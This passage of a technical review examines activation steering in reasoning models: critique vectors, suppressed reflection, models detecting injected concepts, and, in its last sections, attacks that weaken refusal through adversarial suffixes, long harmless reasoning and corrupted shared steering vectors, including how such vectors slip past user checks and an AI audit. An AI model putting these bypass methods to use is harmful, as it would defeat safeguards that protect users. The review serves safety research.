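| Model | Wrong CoT, no planted error | Wrong CoT but right answer, no planted error | Share of wrong CoTs recovered | Wrong CoT but right answer, planted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% | 20.1% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | 11% | 55.1% |
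| R1-distilled 14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | 7% | 77.4% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 74.0% |

The 8B model's 1.9% understates recovery because it is a share of all samples, and most had no error in the CoT. About 11% of the wrong CoTs led to a right answer (1.9 / 17.5), still only a fifth of the rate for planted errors. On MATH500, the 8B model recovered from none of its own errors.

Phan and colleagues conclude that ordinary reasoning does not invoke the critique ability. A simpler explanation is that the planted errors and the models' own errors mostly occur on different problems. GPT-5 inserted errors into every problem, including the large majority that these models can solve, where an error is easier to correct. A model's own errors are concentrated in the problems it finds hard, where a second attempt is likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

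The model may not need to detect an error to get the right answers either. It usually writes out the working again in its final answer. If it recalculates 3 + 4 there, it will get 7 whether or not its activations represented the earlier 6 as a mistake.

The researchers ran several controls that address part of this objection. When they changed the numbers and names in the GSM8K problems, the distilled models still recovered in 69–72% of cases, so the models were not reciting memorised answers. When they hid the question, leaving only the faulty CoT to answer from, recovery fell from 55% to 41% for the 8B model and from 74% to 67% for the 32B model. Starting the answer with "Based on my thinking above" had a similar effect, reducing the 8B model's recovery to 32%.

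These controls show that the models are not simply skipping the CoT and returning to the question. They don't rule out recalculation, which is a useful safeguard but is different from internal verification. The models could still recalculate because the CoT usually repeats the quantities in the problem. In the published example with the question hidden, the CoT still mentions the 16 eggs, the three, the four and the $2 price, which is all the model needs. Another variant closed the CoT immediately after the planted error. Recovery rose to 67% for the 8B model and 80% for the 32B model, as one would expect if they were recalculating and a long faulty argument got in the way.

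### The critique vector

To look for an internal signal of error detection, Phan and colleagues collected two runs for each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions. One had a correct CoT and a correct answer, and the other had a planted error, a wrong CoT and a correct answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer in each run and took the difference in means:

$$v = \mu_{\text{wrong CoT, right answer}} - \mu_{\text{right CoT, right answer}}$$

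They call $v$ the critique vector. The words closest to it include "Wait" and "however" for the 32B model and "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B. A linear probe separated the two kinds of run with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on both datasets.

However, critique is not the only difference between the two sets of runs. In one set, the context contains a faulty argument and the answer contradicts it. A vector for "the preceding text is faulty" or "this answer disagrees with what came before" would therefore separate the sets as well as a vector for critique would.

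To test for this, the researchers applied the probe to runs in which the model failed to recover from a planted error. The probe classified 64–68% of these runs as recovered, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that did recover. The researchers regard 64–68% as close to the 50% expected by chance, and conclude that the probe does not merely detect faulty text. But the probe's classifications were not random, since it identified runs with a correct CoT almost perfectly. If it had learned to detect only recovery, it should have classified nearly all the failed runs as not recovered. It misclassified about two-thirds of them, which suggests that it responds to both recovery and the faulty CoT.

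A new probe, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated recoveries from failures with AUROCs of 0.89–0.99 on GSM8K. Since all these runs had a faulty CoT, its presence cannot explain the separation. However, the activations still came from the answers, so the probe could have detected whether the model repeated or contradicted its earlier conclusion. The probe also compares different groups from those used to build the critique vector, so its success does not show what the steering experiments changed.

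Steering changed how often models recovered from planted errors. Qwen3-4B answered 77% of the altered GSM8K problems correctly without steering, nearly 90% with the critique vector added, and just over 50% with it subtracted. The researchers also asked the models to find the faulty step, if any, in solutions from ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark. Adding the vector raised overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points across the four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Some of the improvement came from the models reporting errors more often. They found about 5% more of the real errors, but Qwen3-4B also flagged more solutions that had no error.

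As a control, they steered with the vector for the word "wrong", which had small and inconsistent effects. This rules out a crude word association, but not a general push towards doubt or longer deliberation. Ruling that out would need a comparison with other meaningful directions of the same length, which Shih and colleagues found to be as effective as the intended direction in their own steering experiment.

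The effect was much smaller on ordinary benchmarks with no planted errors. Each cell gives accuracy with the vector subtracted, with no steering, and with the vector added.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.0 / 56.7 / 56.7 | 50.0 / 46.7 / 53.3 | 50.8 / 57.7 / 62.9 | 92.2 / 93.0 / 92.8 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 40.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 30.0 | 69.4 / 70.7 / 70.7 | 89.2 / 89.9 / 89.9 |
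| R1-distilled 14B | 56.7 / 56.7 / 60.0 | 36.7 / 46.7 / 46.7 | 68.6 / 71.3 / 70.3 | 92.8 / 94.2 / 95.6 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 60.0 / 63.3 / 66.7 | 50.0 / 53.3 / 53.3 | 89.1 / 89.2 / 89.6 | 94.2 / 94.3 / 95.0 |

Adding the vector raised accuracy in 7 of the 16 cases, left it unchanged in 7 and lowered it in 2, though Phan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the gains there amount to one or two questions. Outside AIME, the largest gain is Qwen3-4B's on GSM8K. Its unsteered score was 57.7%, but the same paper reports 96% for this model and dataset in the comparison of natural and planted errors. Something about the steering set-up evidently lowered the score, and the vector may have reversed part of that drop instead of correcting mathematical mistakes. Subtracting the vector had a more consistent effect, lowering accuracy in 13 of the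 16 cases.

### Suppressing and inducing reflection

Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B, which are not reasoning models, on mathematics problems followed by a faulty solution from another source. They added a single word or symbol to the end of the solution and let the model continue. They used words such as "Wait" to prompt reconsideration, words such as "Answer" to prompt an immediate result, and neutral symbols to give no hint.

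| What follows the faulty solution | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Gemma3-4B accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| "#", "%" or an end-of-text marker | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 5.1% | 14.7% |

The researchers averaged the activations at the added word in each condition and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors at that position. Steering from "Answer" towards "Wait" raised accuracy, but by less than writing "Wait" did. Steering in the opposite direction lowered accuracy by more than steering towards "Wait" raised it, and they conclude that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce. They also point out that jailbreaks often demand an immediate reply, which may work partly by preventing the model from reconsidering, but they did not test this on harmful requests.

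The measure they used favours this conclusion. Accuracy can fall for many reasons, including damage to the model, but it can rise only if the model finds the right answer. The contrast with "Answer" also reflects whether the model keeps writing, and Chang and colleagues suggest that suppression mainly strengthens a "stop" signal. They also counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which gives longer responses more chances to be marked correct.

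In other experiments, inducing reflection had the larger effect. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed a direction by comparing activations just before a model writes "wait" with activations at similar tokens where it does not. Strengthening activations along this direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8%. Response length alone does not explain the gain, because forcing the model to continue by inserting "wait" produced even longer responses but only 46.0% accuracy.

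Qwen2.5-7B is not a reasoning model and has plenty of room to improve. In a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, strengthening the direction raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.5% and made responses two and a half times as long, while suppressing it shortened responses by about a third and lowered accuracy to 91.2%. Whether reflection is easier to add or remove depends partly on how much the model already reflects. It also depends on whether the measure is reflective text or correct answers, because more text often brings few extra correct answers.

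### Whether the removed text was doing any checking

The strongest evidence that models can do without much of their reflection comes from work on reducing token use. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the Yan and colleagues who tested safety with and without a CoT) divided CoTs into steps and labelled a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They computed the difference in mean activations between the first tokens of reflective steps and those of other steps, then steered against it at the start of each step. The table gives the change in tokens and in accuracy, in percentage points, at the strongest suppression they report.

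| Test | R1-distilled Llama-8B | R1-distilled Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | −48.5% / −1.8 | −43.2% / −0.1 | −32.4% / −0.1 |
| MATH-500 | −31.6% / −3.8 | −32.2% / −2.2 | −20.9% / −0.3 |
| Accounting | −30.7% / −6.4 | −33.6% / +0.7 | −25.3% / +0.8 |
| Computer science | −25.6% / −7.7 | −23.7% / +0.2 | −11.4% / −0.1 |
| Formal logic | −32.9% / −1.6 | −31.9% / −0.8 | −13.7% / +0.6 |

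QwQ-32B lost almost no accuracy, and the 14B model lost more than a point only on MATH-500. The 8B model got worse on every test, so some of the text that steering removed was useful. On easy MATH-500 questions, which it normally answered correctly more than 80% of the time, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.8%, more than doubling its error rate. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.2% on medium questions and hardly changed on hard ones (12.5% to 12.3%). The researchers sorted the questions by the unsteered model's scores, which slightly exaggerates the fall on easy questions. The pattern is still what one would expect if rechecking helped the model catch slips on problems it could solve but did little for problems it could not.

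Suppression also removed more than reflection steps. Labelled reflection steps made up 23.2% of the 8B model's tokens on GSM8K, but suppression shortened its CoTs by 48.5%, so at least a quarter of the original text must have been cut from steps without a reflection label. Some of those steps may have continued an earlier check, and others may have been ordinary reasoning. Yan and colleagues report that reflection tokens still fell two to three times as much as other tokens.

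In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason why steering against reflection can weaken reasoning in general. The raw difference between reflective and other activations overlaps heavily with a direction that both kinds of reasoning share. They removed the overlap, chose layers where the intervention behaved predictably, and shrank only the part of each activation along the remaining direction. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this cut tokens on MATH-500 by 21.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On the 350 problems they had not used to set up the method, it cut tokens by 23.4% and raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Across three models and two benchmarks, it cut tokens by an average of 16.9%. They chose the strength of the intervention after seeing the results, and all three models belong to the Qwen family.

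An unchanged score means that the removed text seldom changed an answer. The text may still have contained checks, because a check should leave a correct answer as it is. Suppose a model's first answer is right 95% of the time and rechecking corrects a fifth of its errors. Removing the checks would lower the score by only one percentage point, which is about the sampling error in a single run of 500 questions. Strong models on familiar mathematics problems are close to this situation.

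The models may also keep verifying internally after the visible checks disappear, which neither study measured. A more sensitive test would plant errors in the CoT while suppressing reflection. Phan and colleagues came closest to this, using a different direction called the critique vector. Subtracting it lowered recovery from planted errors, and inserting "Wait" raised recovery in every model they tested, so rechecking clearly matters when there is an error the model can fix. An attacker who suppressed rechecking in a strong model might leave ordinary benchmark scores almost unchanged, which would make them a poor way to detect the tampering.

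### Whether an error signal can be used for correction

Yuan and colleagues concluded that their error signal was not causal, whereas Phan and colleagues concluded that their critique vector causally controls error detection and correction. The two groups differ more in their interpretations than in their measurements. Yuan and colleagues counted gains of three or four points on ordinary problems as a failure. Apart from the doubtful GSM8K result, the critique vector's gains on ordinary benchmarks are about as small, and many are zero.

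The large gains are all on planted errors, where the model can usually solve the problem and only has to stop relying on a faulty opening. Making the model rely less on the earlier text in general would be enough, even if the intervention carried no information about where the error was. Correcting a model's own mistake also requires finding a better solution, which the models in Yuan and colleagues' revision test could seldom do. Such a mistake is often evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

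The methods also differ. Yuan and colleagues steered non-reasoning models with a probe's weights, while Phan and colleagues steered reasoning models with a difference-in-means vector. Either difference could have made steering more effective, but neither explains why the critique vector helped much less without a planted error.

Phan and colleagues' best evidence that a direction affects more than the ability to recalculate comes from having models find errors in other people's solutions. This task separates detection from repair, because the model only has to name the faulty step. They derived a second vector from MATH problems and tested it on the harder parts of ProcessBench. Subtracting it lowered accuracy by 16 points in the 14B model and 20 points in the 32B model, while adding it raised accuracy by at most about 5 points. Subtracting the vector clearly disrupted something that error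 detection depends on. But a vector that damaged reasoning in general would also produce large losses, and the published comparison does not include a damaging vector of equal size.

To tell whether the steering direction carries a usable error signal or only creates doubt, researchers would need errors that the model makes naturally on problems it can sometimes solve. They could collect right and wrong attempts at the same problem, stop each one before its final answer, and steer both by the same amount. Steering should make the model revise wrong attempts much more often than right ones if the direction carries a usable error signal, and both about equally if it only creates doubt.

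## Tests of whether models notice and resist altered activations

A model that could detect when someone was changing its activations might be able to warn the user or work around the interference. It would also have to keep reasoning correctly while the change was in place. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in chat models, and found that a model can detect changes very well but resist them poorly.

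### Asking models about injected concepts

The first tests of detection used Anthropic's Claude models and appeared in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey told each model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. To make a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted the average for other words. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the response.

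A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept. The order matters because a steered model soon starts writing about the injected concept and could then work out from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

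The vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, which is evidence against a general bias toward saying yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed detections because this gave it an excuse to mention the word. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

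Opus 4.1 missed most injections, including some that clearly affected what it wrote. With "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. It did much worse when the set-up wasn't explained. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept. A model under attack would be at a further disadvantage because nobody would be asking about its state.

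### What the reports respond to

Lindsey's trials were all either normal or steered, so a model could succeed by reporting anything odd about its state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they did not steer the model but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Gemma-3-27B mostly did too, but Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues added manipulation through the prompt as a third possible answer, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly reported no interference of either kind.

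Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity rather than awareness of internal states. They point out that a simple rule could detect many injections by flagging unusually large activations. Such a rule might still help someone running a model, but it would also flag strange prompts and would not show where the interference was.

They also summarise a separate criticism from Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), that models can detect an anomaly but cannot identify the injected concept. Opus 4.1 did identify concepts in Lindsey's test, where a response counted only if it named the right one. The results may differ because the tests used different models.

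### Training models to detect steering

Training greatly improves models' ability to detect altered activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on injections of 500 concepts, made about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The models learned to reply with a sentence that named the injected concept or said there was none. The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts and, for five of them, measured how often steering produced a chosen wrong answer to 150 factual questions.

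| Model | Detection, before → after training | Concept named, after | Steered to the wrong answer, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% → 94.8% | 70.8% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% → 86.9% | 68.5% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
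| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm on unaltered inputs. The low detection rates before training may understate what the activations contain. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report that *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models carry a detection signal, which the final layers suppress.

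Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected detection to be learnable because steering shifts activations away from their usual values. Suppose that normal activations at the injection point follow a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$. When someone adds $\alpha v$, the best possible detector separates steered from normal activations by

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

standard deviations. Steering is therefore easier to detect when it is strong, or when it pushes in a direction along which activations normally vary little. Detection should also rise sharply once the strength passes some threshold. For Gemma 2 9B, it went from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

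The trained detector only recognises vectors that point in certain directions. In Gemma 2 9B, it caught 91% of vectors from a logistic-regression probe, which point nearly the same way as the training vectors, but only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which were scaled to the same length but point elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognise a family of directions rather than anomalies in general. This is partly because one training example in eight paired a random vector with the reply that nothing was there. An attacker might evade the detector by building the vector differently, but the vector would still have to steer the model effectively, which this test did not measure.

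### Why detection did not bring resistance

All five models in the factual test became easier to steer after the training. The researchers also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests. At the strongest setting, the original model complied with 19% of them and the trained model with 55%.

Much of that gap existed without steering, when the trained model complied with 23% of the requests and the original with 1%. Steering added 32 percentage points for the trained model and 18 for the original. The training therefore weakened refusal by itself, as light fine-tuning often does, and also made the model more responsive to steering. These rates may be inflated because a pattern-matching judge scored the responses.

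The factual results have a similar problem. Strong steering often made the original models write gibberish, which counts as a failure of the steering because it doesn't contain the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, probably because they had practised writing normal sentences with vectors in their activations, and they often gave the wrong answer that the vector favoured.

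The training also damaged some models. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and it had the largest increase in susceptibility. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest the increase might be connected with Gemma's strong detection, but damage explains the pattern better, because compared with Gemma, Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections and became less susceptible. Comparing each trained model only with its original cannot separate the effect of learning to detect steering from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Separating them would require a control model fine-tuned by the same amount on other data.

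The way the detector works partly explains why the models failed to use what they had learned. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers injected vectors at layer 28 and tracked the resulting change through later layers. Over the next 13 layers, changes from different concepts turned towards one shared direction, and their cosine similarity with it rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. That direction makes the model answer "Yes" when asked about an injection, but reporting the change does not cancel it. To resist, the model would have to subtract the vector's effect or ignore it when choosing an answer, and the training rewarded neither.

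Late detection also makes resistance harder. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection signal rose above its normal level only around layer 34, after the vector had affected several layers. A signal that late can reach the lower layers only through the text the model writes, and the factual test asked for an immediate answer. The tests scored only the answers, so they do not show whether the models had detected these particular vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly under steering instead of only reporting it.

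### Recovery while the steering continues

Some models resist steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models how to do everyday things, such as organising a closet. They steered each model along an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token it wrote, and adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. They counted a response as endogenous steering resistance (ESR) when the model restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

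With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and 3.8% met the definition of ESR. The rate was below 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 responses. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, which still included an irrelevant law of optics. The judge ignored silent recoveries, so these rates may understate how much the smaller models resist.

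Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its ESR rate to 14.8%. About half of the restarts still helped, so the instruction made attempts at recovery more frequent but no more effective. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction had the same effect.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in recovery. They found 26 that responded differently to answers that matched their question than to answers that belonged to another question. Switching these features off lowered the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off 26 random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new questions, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three responses out of roughly 240 in each condition. About half of the 26 features were no more active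 for mismatched answers than for matching ones, so the set does not simply detect off-topic text.

A restart could mean that the model had detected the steering, or only that it had reacted to its own off-topic text. To find out which, the researchers had an unsteered copy of the model continue the beginnings of off-topic responses. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering made the model less likely to restart and less able to correct its answer.

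After the restart, the steering is still pushing the model off-topic, and the model might stay on topic only because it now has relevant text to continue from. To test this, the researchers ran a second control on 447 ESR cases, comparing the text after the restart with a steered continuation of ordinary on-topic text of the same length.

| What the steered model continued from | Relevance score |
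| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered response | 30.4 |
| Its own restart | 54.5 |

Relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the restart may help more than ordinary text does, or that restarting may engage internal mechanisms. But the comparison favours the restarts, because a case counts as ESR only if the second attempt beat the first, while the other continuations were not selected for improvement. This selection could explain some of the remaining difference, but the experiment does not show how much.

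These results provide little evidence about attacks on refusal. McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete features because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal, and steering away from refusal is abstract. It also keeps the model on topic, since a compliant answer to a harmful request is what the user asked for. It would therefore not trigger a restart in a model that restarts when its text stops matching the question.

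### Recovery from altered reasoning text

Reasoning models write phrases like "wait" far more readily than chat models do, and they recover well when someone tampers with their text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's chain of thought at one of five points, altered it and let the model continue eight times. The alterations were harmless changes (such as a correct step by another model), noise (such as a paragraph from Wikipedia) or deliberate errors (such as an invented mathematical fact).

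Most models reached the right answer in more than half of the continuations for nearly every problem. Alterations near the start did more harm, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The Wikipedia paragraph also made the remaining reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model.

Expressions of doubt became much more common just after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one case, a model working on a problem about a two-digit number came to a passage about slavery, wrote that it had nothing to do with the problem, and resumed solving it. Paraphrasing instead removed many expressions of doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration.

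von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. Paraphrasing is imperfect evidence for this because it rewrote the whole CoT up to the cut, while the other alterations changed only the last step. A more direct test was to add "Wait" after each alteration. On the logic problems, this raised the share of problems on which most continuations were right by up to 20.5 points when the alteration was the start of an unrelated CoT. For wrong steps and invented facts, the gain was about one point or less. The models already recovered from most of these errors, which left little room for improvement.

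Recovery is less reliable in other settings. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 language models partial solutions to school mathematics problems. A single wrong calculation lowered the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, while larger models lost much less. The 13 models continued a short solution from a dataset, whereas von Recum and colleagues had each model continue its own long CoT, which still contained correct work from before the alteration.

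### From altered text to altered activations

Even reliable recovery from altered text would not show that a model can recover from altered activations. Let $f$ be the normal model, $f_\delta$ the same model with a perturbation $\delta$ in its activations, $x$ the question and $c$ the CoT so far. When someone changes the text to $c'$ or perturbs the activations, the next token $y$ comes from

$$\text{altered text: } y \sim f(x, c') \qquad\qquad \text{altered activations: } y \sim f_{\delta}(x, c)$$

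A normal model that reads an altered chain of thought (CoT) can check it against the question. When the activations are altered instead, the model doing the checking is itself perturbed, so it may miss the error, or notice it and repeat it on the next attempt. The perturbation also inserts no wrong sentence for the model to find, and it affects the text only through what the model writes under its influence.

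The ESR experiment shows how much active steering hinders recovery in a chat model. An unsteered copy read the same kind of off-topic text and repaired it about twice as reliably. The refusal experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest the same for a reasoning model, which, given the same steered CoTs, refused far more often once they stopped steering its answer.

An attacker could also target a reasoning model's rechecking directly. The experiments on reflection showed that steering can suppress much of the visible rechecking, which would remove the expressions of doubt that seem to help with altered text. A brief change to the activations should be easier to recover from than a sustained one, because the model then runs normally again, with only the altered keys and values remaining.

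Tests of steering detection have included reasoning models but given them little or no room to reason. Singh and colleagues took Qwen3-32B's answer from the first token it generated. The prompts in *Latent Introspection* make the model begin its reply with "The answer is", and those in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* include a command that turns off the chain of thought. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained QwQ-32B to report injections in a single sentence. It learned to detect 94.8% of them, but they did not include it in their resistance tests.

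A CoT could make a difference because it can carry a detection signal from the later layers back to the lower ones. If a reasoning model wrote early in its CoT that something was interfering with it, the layers below the injection point would process that warning normally at every later step. The layers above would still have to use the warning while being steered.

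## Attack demonstrations through prompts, shared vectors and cached states

In the experiments described so far, the researchers ran the model themselves and could change any activation. An attacker can't do this to a model on someone else's server, but may be able to send it a prompt, publish a steering vector that its operator downloads, or get contaminated keys and values into its KV cache. Researchers have demonstrated all three kinds of attack in the laboratory, but only the prompt attacks clearly targeted reasoning models.

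### Prompts that lower caution

Many attacks on chat models use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding adversarial suffixes, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose which suffix tokens to replace, and keeps replacements that make the model more likely to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". A chat model that opens this way often goes on to comply. Yamaguchi and colleagues found GCG much less effective on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A reasoning model tends to begin by restating the question or thinking about how to do the task, even when it later refuses, so its first words are a poor predictor of whether it will comply. An attacker could try to force a longer opening, but that takes more computation and can make the model incoherent.

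They therefore searched for a prompt that would make the model open its response with the words the ablated model had produced, and that would also reduce the component of its early CoT activations along the caution direction. They had found this direction by comparing cautious and incautious CoTs. The search minimised the square of the component, which pushed it towards zero rather than towards negative values, in effect imitating directional ablation.

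The researchers ran the search separately for each of 116 harmful requests, then read the final answers and judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Goal of the search | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | about 17% |
| Imitate the ablated model's opening | 31% |
| Imitate the opening and lower caution | 57% |

The last two attacks differ only in the caution term, so the gap between them is the best evidence that targeting an internal direction helps. With 116 requests, each rate has a 95% margin of error of up to about 9 points. The 57% rate also comes from the best of four settings tried on the same requests, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than 26 points, but it is too large to be explained by chance. Answers that hedge or include irrelevant material count as successes, so the success rate isn't comparable with the StrongREJECT score of 0.78 from direct ablation.

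The prompts transferred poorly to other models. Yamaguchi and colleagues took the suffixes from a slightly stronger version of the attack and tried them on two other DeepSeek-R1 distillations. Success rose by 13 percentage points on the Qwen-7B model and by 3 points on the Qwen-14B model. They call this test an initial assessment. All three models learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but a direction in the Llama model's activations may not have a counterpart in a Qwen model that the same text would affect. Huang and colleagues (2024) had reported good transfer for the attack on chat models on which this one was based.

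Because the attack transfers poorly, it would be most useful against a service that runs a known open-weight model. Anyone who runs the model themselves could ablate the direction instead.

The model sometimes described the suffix as suspicious in its CoT. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that part of the request looked jumbled and might be an attempt to get around content filters. Such remarks appeared with every version of the attack, but the researchers did not measure whether the remarks made refusal more likely. The models tested by von Recum and colleagues also expressed doubt when their reasoning contained a foreign passage. An attacker might avoid suspicion by searching for more natural-sounding suffixes, which Yamaguchi and colleagues leave to future work.

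### Long harmless reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the source of the Qwen3-14B ablation result described earlier, mainly reports that the refusal signal weakens when a reasoning model works through a long stretch of harmless reasoning before it deals with a harmful request. This allows a simpler attack that uses readable text and doesn't need a suffix that looks like gibberish.

This seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' finding that later reasoning seldom changes whether a model refuses. But most of their prompts had an obvious outcome, whereas a hijacking prompt is meant to produce an unusual CoT. The result is closer to that of Yang and colleagues, who overturned about half of one model's refusals just by giving it different CoTs to answer from.

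Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this would not count as an attack on internal representations, because the refusal signal weakens only as a result of the prompt.

### Corrupted steering vectors

People who run open-weight models share steering vectors much as they share models. The Hugging Face website hosts ready-made vectors for several popular models, and llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, can apply a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. Some people also share texts from which others can compute a vector. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange as still small compared with the sharing of whole models.

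In one attack, the attacker publishes a vector with a harmless purpose, such as making a model write in lower case. The vector is the difference in means between two sets of 20 texts, which contain the same requests with and without an instruction to use lower case. The attacker leaves the instruction alone but replaces a few other words with near-synonyms, such as "describe" for "write" or "message" for "letter". Each replacement shifts the means slightly, and a gradient search keeps the replacements that turn the vector towards the direction that suppresses refusal. The search changes about 4–6% of the tokens in total.

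The harmless purpose survives because the vector doesn't have to turn very far. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vector $v$ and the anti-refusal direction, then adding $\alpha v$ moves the activations by

$$\text{along the anti-refusal direction: } \alpha \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta \qquad\qquad \text{at right angles to it: } \alpha \lVert v \rVert \sin\theta$$

For the lower-case vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack raised $\cos\theta$ from 0.007 to 0.48, so the component pushing away from refusal grew from less than 1% of the vector's length to 48%. The perpendicular component, which produces nearly all of the lower-case effect, was still 88% of the vector's length.

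The researchers tested four vectors (Spanish, French, lower case and bold text) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, neither of which is a reasoning model. With a corrupted vector, the models answered 20–55% of 100 harmful requests. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and did not count incoherent ones. With the original vectors, the rate was below 11% for seven of the eight vector-model pairs and 25% for the eighth. Corruption raised the rate by 19 to 51 percentage points.

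A careful user might make three checks before relying on such a vector:

1. The user can recompute the vector from the published texts. It will match, because the attacker computed it correctly from texts that were already corrupted.
2. The user can read the texts, or have a language model read them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 17 of 960 corrupted texts as harmful or tampered with, which is less than one for each set of 40, and none of the originals. An attacker could run the same audit first and replace whatever it flagged.
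3. The user can try the vector on harmless requests. Its advertised effect changed by 11 percentage points at most, and the largest changes were improvements.

The third check would have exposed one of the eight vectors, Gemma's lower-case vector, which produced lower-case text only 14% of the time even before the researchers corrupted it. To expose the other seven, a user would have to try harmful requests, which few people would think of doing with a vector for writing in Spanish.

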